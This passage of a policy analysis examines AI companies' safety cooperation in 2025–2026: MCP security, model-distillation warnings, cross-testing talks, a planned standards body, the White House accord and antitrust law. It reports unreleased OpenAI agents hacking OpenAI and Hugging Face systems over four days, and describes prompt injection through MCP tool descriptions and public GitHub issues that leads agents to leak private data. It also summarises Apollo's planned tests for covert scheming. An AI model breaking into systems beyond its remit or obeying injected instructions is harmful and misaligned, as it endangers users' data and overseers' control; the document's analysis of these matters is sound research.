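These cases support the theory better than the payment protocols do. The companies share formats fairly freely but are more protective of supply and prices, where a rival's gain hurts them more directly.

### Keeping MCP secure

A security flaw in MCP threatens every company whose product uses the protocol. If firms cooperate on safety when doing so protects something they all sell, they should cooperate on MCP's security.

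The best-known weakness is that a model may follow instructions hidden in the text it receives, including a server's description of its tools, which the host passes to the model. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through tool descriptions in April 2025. The next month they showed that an attack could also come through a legitimate server. A stranger could post instructions in a public GitHub project, and an agent that read them while it had access to the owner's private projects might copy private material into public view.

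Other weaknesses were ordinary software faults. In June 2025 Asana, which makes software for managing work, found that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed one customer's data to another. It took the server offline for nearly two weeks and fixed the bug. A widely used program for reaching MCP servers over the internet had a flaw that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. The program's maintainer fixed the flaw in June, before the security company JFrog published the details in July. Asana and the maintainer each repaired their own software without rivals taking part.

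Rivals did work together on MCP's rules for signing in. The first version had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was connecting. Anthropic's project added one in March 2025, but security specialists found it hard to fit into the systems companies already used. Microsoft's identity experts, Anthropic and others redesigned it, and the project published the result that June. The new rules also made it harder for a malicious server to obtain a pass meant for another service and use it there. The companies contributed mainly engineers' time. The shared replacement came three months after the flawed design, which is fast compared with the twenty months FMF members took to sign an agreement.

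The makers of other agent software have shared security work too. The first stable version of A2A, in March 2026, introduced signed agent cards, which let an agent check that a card comes from the company named on it. In November Nvidia gave another Linux Foundation body OpenShell, a system that restricts which tools and services an agent can use. According to *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026), more than 100 organisations use OpenShell, and Nvidia and Google plan to connect it to Google's software for running agents. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when any company feels safe enough to run more agents.

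The complementarity explanation predicts this, but so do the other explanations. A public specification contains no secrets about how a company trains its models, rivals can read each other's contributions, and rules for signing in raise few antitrust questions. Security work on MCP is therefore evidence that the word "safety" doesn't in itself put companies off, but not evidence of which of the usual obstacles matters most.

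Hidden instructions are harder to deal with through a shared specification, because much of the defence lies in training the model to ignore them, and companies compete on how well they do this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick with hidden instructions than any other frontier model. Customers choosing an agent to read their email would care about that claim, and Anthropic would lose its advantage if it taught OpenAI and Google how to match it.

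## Safety cooperation in 2026, before and after the Hugging Face attack

AI companies compete on how well their models resist hidden instructions, but by April 2026 they were cooperating against another kind of misuse, the copying of their models. That month, OpenAI confirmed that it was exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic and Google also took part.

### Copied models and restricted ones

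In distillation, a copier asks a developer's model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. If someone distils Claude and sells the result at a tenth of the price, some buyers will switch from ChatGPT or Gemini, so OpenAI and Google will lose revenue even though nobody copied their models.

Suppose, using invented figures, that such a copy would cost each of the three developers 300 in lost sales, and that a warning from one of them lowers the chance of a successful copy by 0.05. The developer that sends the warning saves an expected 15 in its own sales. It shares details of some suspicious accounts, or a pattern in their questions, from which competitors learn little about how it trains models. If sharing this costs it less than 15, it should send the warning even if it gets nothing in return.

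The companies had reason to worry about cheap competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. Many open-weight models come from China. Each firm protects its own revenue by warning the others about copying.

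That spring Anthropic also gave other companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It limited access to a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations on 2 June, Fortune (2026) reported. Early access lets a company fix its software before attackers have a comparable model.

This joint defence was useful, but it resembled a sale to selected customers more than an exchange between rivals. Anthropic chose the partners and kept control of the model. It also had a commercial interest, since a bank that has relied on Mythos to secure its systems is a likely customer for the next version.

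### Talks on testing each other's models

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic neared a deal to test each other's models, and their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this on 21 September. Each company would have used the other's API to look for vulnerabilities and hidden risks. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, the draft covered only models already on sale, and neither company would have kept the other's data. The contract would have formalised the kind of testing the companies did once in 2025.

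Accounts differ on when the talks took place. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint described them as ongoing in September. The South Korean report *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* (SBS) puts them early in the year, before OpenAI's security incidents in July. Someone who knew about the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal by then, and both companies declined to comment. The earlier date is more likely because The Information's headline uses the past tense and its summary suggests that one answer to OpenAI's troubles "could lie in the recent past".

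*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan relies on The AI Daily Brief's summary of the reporting. No further news of the agreement seems to have appeared by early December, so it is not known to be in force.

Ehsan suggests two reasons a company might withdraw. A tester who can question a model can also collect answers that could be used to copy it. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this, but neither company could easily check what the other had kept.

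Ehsan's other reason is legal liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about a dangerous fault and OpenAI sold the model anyway, a court could treat the warning as proof that OpenAI knew. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, proposed on 15 September that competing laboratories review each other's models before release. He said a company that ignored a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. That prospect would make companies take warnings seriously, but also make them reluctant to receive any. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing can't last as a voluntary practice, because the first company to accept it creates a record of its faults while the others don't.

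He probably overstates his case. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering findings about each other's models in 2025, when the risks of copying and lawsuits were just as real. But a continuing contract would expose them to those risks for longer and would cover faults that neither could predict when signing.

### The attack and the call to slow down

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents spent four days hacking into the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began a complete review of its safety strategy, SBS reports.

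Employees of AI companies addressed the pace of AI development in a letter dated 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He worried that AI's growing ability to build its own successors, combined with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, could lead to far greater damage within months. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* quotes his central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He expected progress to stay rapid even with a slowdown, and wanted companies to use the extra time well.

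The essay contained a three-part plan. Anthropic committed to one part without waiting for its rivals, promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

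None of this amounted to a pacing agreement, because nobody promised to hold back a particular model or said what rate of progress would be slow enough. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei thought coordination on pace would require an antitrust waiver, that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

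The promise on evaluators was easier to make because Anthropic can admit outsiders whether or not OpenAI does. But if both companies let in competent evaluators, each could learn from the published reports whether the other was keeping its word. A pacing agreement would need some check of this kind.

### A standards authority run by the companies

Three of the companies were already discussing common rules when Amodei's essay appeared. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the work had been under way for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), so it probably began in August, between the attack and the essay.

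The planned body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No launch appears to have been announced by early December.

李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of the same report. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also specify how companies must carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

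That last task could matter most because, under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its own risk limits. If SAFA defined what counts as crossing a limit, a company would find it harder to reinterpret its promise just before a profitable release. The other tasks would require less of the companies. With a common form for reporting incidents, for example, each company would still choose what to disclose.

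The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test the latest models.

#### The financial model

The companies took their idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. Hassabis had made the comparison in July, when he proposed a standards body backed by the US government. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and expulsion usually puts the broker out of business.

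A SAFA without government oversight would lack most of this power. A company that disliked a decision could leave and keep selling its models. Such a SAFA would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than the nuclear industry's regulated scheme.

The companies seem to have wanted more government involvement than they got. They first sought federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. According to 李, the White House had considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry and had drafted an order. The plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

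#### Who may be left out

The planners expected to leave Meta and many makers of open models out of the first round of assessments. SAFA would decide which models are capable enough to need assessment, so these developers could come under its standards later. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, with the leading companies writing a test that their challengers must pass.

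Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable and "don't have huge moats". In the first round, though, the burden of SAFA's tests would fall on the companies that founded it, not on developers of weaker models. The danger to competition would come later, if the founders set rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

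Meta is also absent partly by choice. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

SAFA's choice of scientific advisers could create conflicts of interest. The possible advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR evaluates AI models, so it could seek accreditation from a body that Barnes advises. Some of the possible advisers had not yet been approached, so this may never arise.

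Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already belong to the FMF and could have given it these tasks. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that formalises self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

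Each company is to set up four layers of control. Its engineers monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure it doesn't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

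Almost all of this happens inside one company or between a company and an auditor it has hired. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits whose results can't be compared. The only promise that involves cooperation between rivals is to meet regularly and develop industry standards.

Zuckerberg may have been able to sign because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls, which is close to the approach he prefers. Amodei, who wanted much more, told reporters it was only "a start". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both their companies belong to the FMF, so the fact that they didn't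 sign is weak evidence that they oppose safety cooperation in general.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories and the White House announced some dates, as CNA reported.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will put internal controls in place |
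| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. An outsider can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, but not how carefully the auditor works. None of the published deadlines covers the standards that the companies are supposed to develop together.

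### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, ITPro reports. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, and expects OpenAI's researchers to be the main readers of its work.

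Apollo has published the most detail, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. Six of its staff are to work within OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. To answer this, Apollo will test four claims:

- Training has not rewarded such behaviour.
- Demanding tests don't bring it out.
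- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model planned it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes something, it may explain how the removal weakens its case. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

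With these protections, OpenAI is showing the evaluators much more than it would have shown Anthropic under the testing contract. This supports the view that concerns about confidentiality limit what companies share. But the evaluators are also not competitors, so OpenAI would lose little even if they learned a good deal.

Critics say OpenAI has given less than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees with doubts about a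 model from getting in touch.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said there are no standards yet for evaluators who work inside a company, which makes companies harder to compare. Readers would learn little from Apollo's report on OpenAI about how OpenAI compares with Anthropic unless someone asked Anthropic the same questions under similar conditions.

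### The Paris call

In November the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards.

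The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, although Google was planning SAFA with two of the signatories. An early warning under the call therefore need not reach Google, but OpenAI or Anthropic could still send it one through the FMF. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

OpenAI had asked for international standards in September. Rai reports that it wanted common measures of how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, common requirements for human oversight of that research, a shared way to classify incidents, and benchmarks for judging safeguards. But it did not want these standards to automatically become requirements for licences or approval before release. The proposal mostly dealt with measurement, as one would expect if companies disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

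### Fear, pressure or reputation

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Who deals with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on model copying | Operating by April | FMF members with one another |
| Testing each other's models | Negotiated early in 2026, no signature confirmed | OpenAI and Anthropic with each other |
| Slowing development | Proposed in September, no agreement | Rivals with one another |
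| SAFA | Planned, no known launch | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with one another |
| White House accord | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | Mostly each company with its own auditor |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Signed, first phase | OpenAI with four outside organisations |
| Paris call | Signed, enforcement unclear | Companies with governments and outside testers |

After the attack, the companies signed agreements mainly with outsiders. By December they had not carried out their plans to work with one another, and the only exchange between rivals known to be operating protects their revenue. The companies may have acted because they feared a rival's accident, governments pressed them, or they wanted a reputation for safety.

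A company that fears a rival's accident should want to work with that rival by warning it, testing its models or agreeing on rules. In the earlier example about sharing a finding, a warning is worthwhile once the developer expects to lose more than 750 from the rival's accident. The Hugging Face attack may well have raised some companies' estimates of their losses above such a threshold. The talks on SAFA fit this explanation, since they seem to have started within weeks of the attack.

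But testing a rival's models is the most direct way to prevent its accidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated a contract before July to test each other's. There is no sign that they revived it afterwards, even though Musk had suggested something similar and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Fear of rivals' accidents also does little to explain why SAFA's first round left out Meta, unless the planners thought Meta's models were too weak to cause a comparable accident.

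Government pressure fits the dates of the signatures better. The White House told the three companies to agree among themselves, then obtained the accord, then set its deadlines at a meeting with the signatories. OpenAI itself linked its evaluators to the accord. Pressure also explains why each company promised mainly to control itself, which is what the White House asked for. Thezvi objects that nobody forced OpenAI to admit the evaluators. No law did, but a company that has signed an accord with the president has a strong reason to be seen carrying it out.

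State governments were pushing harder. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September. On 18 November he released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 2019 analysis with Askell and Brundage, was one of the expert advisers. The recommendations came too late to have caused the accord or OpenAI's agreements, but companies could see stricter rules coming, which would give them a reason to prefer federal standards they had helped write.

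Concern for reputation best explains why Altman made his promise of 12 September so quickly, and perhaps why OpenAI delivered less than he had promised. A company earns praise as soon as it makes a public promise, before it has to deal with the drawbacks of giving outsiders real access. Investors were also paying attention. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

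Fear of accidents best fits the start of the SAFA talks, and government pressure best fits what the companies signed. The cross-testing talks came before both the attack and the accord, so neither can explain them. Concern for reputation also explains little about those talks, since the companies negotiated in private and declined to discuss the matter when it became public. They may have found their 2025 tests of each other's models useful enough to repeat.

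## Whether antitrust law explains the hesitation, 2004 to 2026

When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies slow down, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He thought antitrust law might hinder some of the cooperation he wanted. If legal risk is the main reason rivals hesitate to cooperate on safety, they should hesitate most over agreements to slow development, where the risk is greatest, and much less over exchanging findings or testing each other's models.

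### Warnings and delays under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They use two tests, which the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of pacing agreements. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning a court won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

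If Anthropic told Google about a phrase that gets past the safeguards on both companies' models, Google could fix the flaw, and each company would still decide for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Customers would lose nothing, so the exchange should easily pass the rule of reason. If the two companies instead agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company could win them over by releasing first. A court could treat that as a limit on output. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production.

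In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to discuss fees with clients who hadn't yet chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

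A developer's warning to a rival can cause legal trouble if it reveals the developer's plans, for example by mentioning a dangerous capability in "our next model, due in March". The developer can usually avoid this by describing the flaw without mentioning its plans. Testing models already on sale also carries little risk, because it doesn't reveal future releases. Elon Musk's proposal that laboratories review each other's models before release would carry more risk, particularly if they agreed to wait for each other's approval.

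Amodei also suggested capability checkpoints. In Holland & Knight's example, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to obtain certain alignment certifications before developing it further. This resembles a safety standard, but it would also slow every company that reached the checkpoint. Holland & Knight thinks a court would take a very different view of companies that paid for safety research together but each set their own timetables.

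### Protection for research ventures and standards bodies

Anyone who wins a private antitrust suit can collect three times the damage they suffered. Congress passed a law in 1984 that reduced this liability for joint research, and in 1993 extended it to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual damage, plus interest and legal costs.

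The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers that tested each other's models under a contract could probably use it. It doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement would, except where the venture needs the restriction to protect its secrets. The Act also does little for a quick warning between engineers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that such exchanges often have no formal contract, so there is nothing to notify.

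In 2004 Congress extended both protections to standards bodies, which had reason to worry about triple damages. In 1982 the Supreme Court had held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after committee volunteers, one of them from a competing manufacturer, used its boiler safety code to cast doubt on a device made by a small company called Hydrolevel. The 2004 law limits what a standards body can owe but does not cover the companies that take part, so a manufacturer that misuses a safety committee against a rival still faces triple damages.

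To qualify, a standards body must also be open, balance different interests, offer a right of appeal and work by consensus. MCP fits these conditions poorly because Anthropic employs both lead maintainers, who can veto changes. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) might not qualify either, unless its three founders gave outsiders a real say. Standards bodies therefore have no great legal advantage over joint safety projects. MCP's early adopters hardly needed such an advantage, because each company decided separately to support a format that anyone could use.

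### Official guidance, 2014 to 2024

In the early 2010s, companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement in April 2014 that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. They reasoned that such information is technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. For instance, a company might share a malicious file's digital fingerprint to help rivals block an attack.

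The 2014 statement wasn't much of a change in policy. The Justice Department had told an electricity research group in 2000 that it didn't intend to challenge a plan to share such information, but companies were still hesitating fourteen years later. The statement also couldn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts the sharing of cyber-threat information for defensive purposes from federal antitrust law. According to Just Security, the statute may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of it.

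In December 2024 the agencies withdrew a broader document, their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which described how officials would assess joint projects. Under the guidelines, the agencies would not ordinarily challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. The leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit, so they mainly lost a general explanation of how officials think. Andrew Ferguson, then one of five FTC commissioners, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies later asked for public comments on a replacement.

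The withdrawal is a rough test of how much such guidance matters. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement about three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic began testing each other's models that June. Losing the guidelines evidently didn't stop either project, though the lawyers had done most of their work on the agreement before the withdrawal.

### The exemption bill

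Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give AI companies an antitrust exemption. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026) records a House version introduced the same day, with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the bill chiefly as a defence against Chinese espionage and called it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". John Connell of Google welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks, but didn't mention delaying models.

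The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes further than that presentation suggests. It exempts companies that share information or help one another in response to certain risks, and companies that agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include theft or distillation by China and certain other countries, help with weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight. Self-improving AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes. A pacing agreement like the one Amodei proposed two months later could therefore qualify for the exemption.

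Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, and the public couldn't obtain the notice under freedom of information law. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. The second point could be hard to prove, because firms can profit from jointly slowing research that is hard to copy, even when the research poses no danger. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

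Senators also tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, although the word "sought" in the headline suggests that it was later removed. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export restrictions to the bill but doesn't mention adding an antitrust exemption to it, so the exemption's chances were unclear. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

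### Officials and plaintiffs respond

Amodei's essay drew a fairly obscure bill into a public dispute. On 14 September, two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, as Stan reported. The next day OpenAI confirmed its talks with Anthropic and Google on safety standards. OpenAI evidently thought it could hold these talks without a waiver. That is reasonable for talks about testing and incident reports, but the companies might still need a waiver to agree on a slower pace.

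Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, objected on 15 September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. A moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Regulation can keep new firms out because compliance is harder for them to afford, and an exemption would let established firms agree to compete less with one another. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies had similar worries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

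Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978. The plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

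The complaint contains no leaked documents. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Courts have sometimes inferred a conspiracy from an invitation that competitors accepted. The Supreme Court did so in 1939, after a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors and each could see that the others had received them. But since 2007 the Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, rather than companies acting alike for their own reasons. The replies to Amodei didn't mention any model, date or rate of progress. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 ten days after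 the suit, which makes it harder to argue that subscribers had lost anything. No court seems to have ruled on the suit by early December.

The Justice Department was more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that anyone at a frontier laboratory who had a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq also cites a Bloomberg report of 21 September that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. Woodward pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

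Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This is compatible with OpenAI's September statement, since the companies could reasonably think that talks about standards are already legal but a joint slowdown is not.

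In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw some value in official guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, and suggested that the Justice Department promptly answer requests for business review letters, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Another thought existing law was sufficient and preferred that the government regulate frontier models directly.

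A third expert disputed the idea that courts could simply weigh safety against lost competition. The 1978 decision arguably forbids such weighing, and officials who accepted safety as a justification might have to accept other social goals too. This expert wanted guidance instead of an exemption because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute. Only one of the quoted experts was open to an exemption. The Chamber didn't name any of them, so readers can't easily judge how representative they are.

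### Legal risk compared with the record

| Kind of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tool formats | Low, unless a format shuts out a rival | Rivals adopted MCP within months |
| Exchanging safety findings | Low, if companies leave out their plans | Agreement took 20 months; amount exchanged unknown |
| Testing models already on sale | Low | Done in 2025; no later contract confirmed |
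| Common safety rules | Moderate, and higher if the rules exclude challengers | SAFA planned, no known launch |
| Pacing agreement | High | None |

The absence of a pacing agreement fits the antitrust explanation, but it is weak evidence because every other explanation predicts it too. A slowdown costs companies revenue, and they can't easily check whether rivals are keeping to it. It is more informative that rivals moved much faster on tool formats than on exchanging safety findings, even though both carry a low legal risk.

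Antitrust law can't explain all of the twenty months it took to reach the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. The legal and technical preparations took about a year, and part of the legal work was to protect confidential information. Something else held the members back for the remaining eight months or so, perhaps just the work of setting up a new organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in under three months, although they too were competitors exchanging information about their products.

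The best evidence for the antitrust explanation comes from distillation, which the Forum's members have a strong shared commercial interest in stopping. Yet according to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. The difference makes legal sense because a company that receives a list of suspicious accounts can decide for itself whether to block them, while companies that agree to refuse the same customers may be organising a boycott. Complementarity can't explain why the members stopped at identification, because all of them would gain from going further.

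Just Security also argues that legal uncertainty deters lawful cooperation. Researchers who notice a shared flaw need to act quickly, but a lawyer who must study the facts of each exchange may find it easier to refuse. Employees of some leading developers often say privately that this happens. Private remarks are hard to check, and the article was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the Banks–Schiff bill, so they have a stake in the argument. But company lawyers have a new reason for caution after *Buist*, in which the plaintiffs used a public request for legal clarity as evidence.

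How much antitrust risk deters a company from cooperating depends on what it expects to gain. In an earlier example, a developer gained 20 by warning a rival and lost 15 in secrets and lead time, for a net gain of 5. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a court finds the warning illegal and puts the damage at 200. Triple damages would be 600, an expected cost of 6, which exceeds the net gain, so the developer should stay silent. With single damages the expected cost is only 2, and it should send the warning. The same legal risk would hardly matter to a firm that expected to gain 84 from a shared tool standard. Antitrust law can therefore prevent safety cooperation mainly where companies have little to gain from it, and the complementarity explanation also predicts hesitation in those cases.

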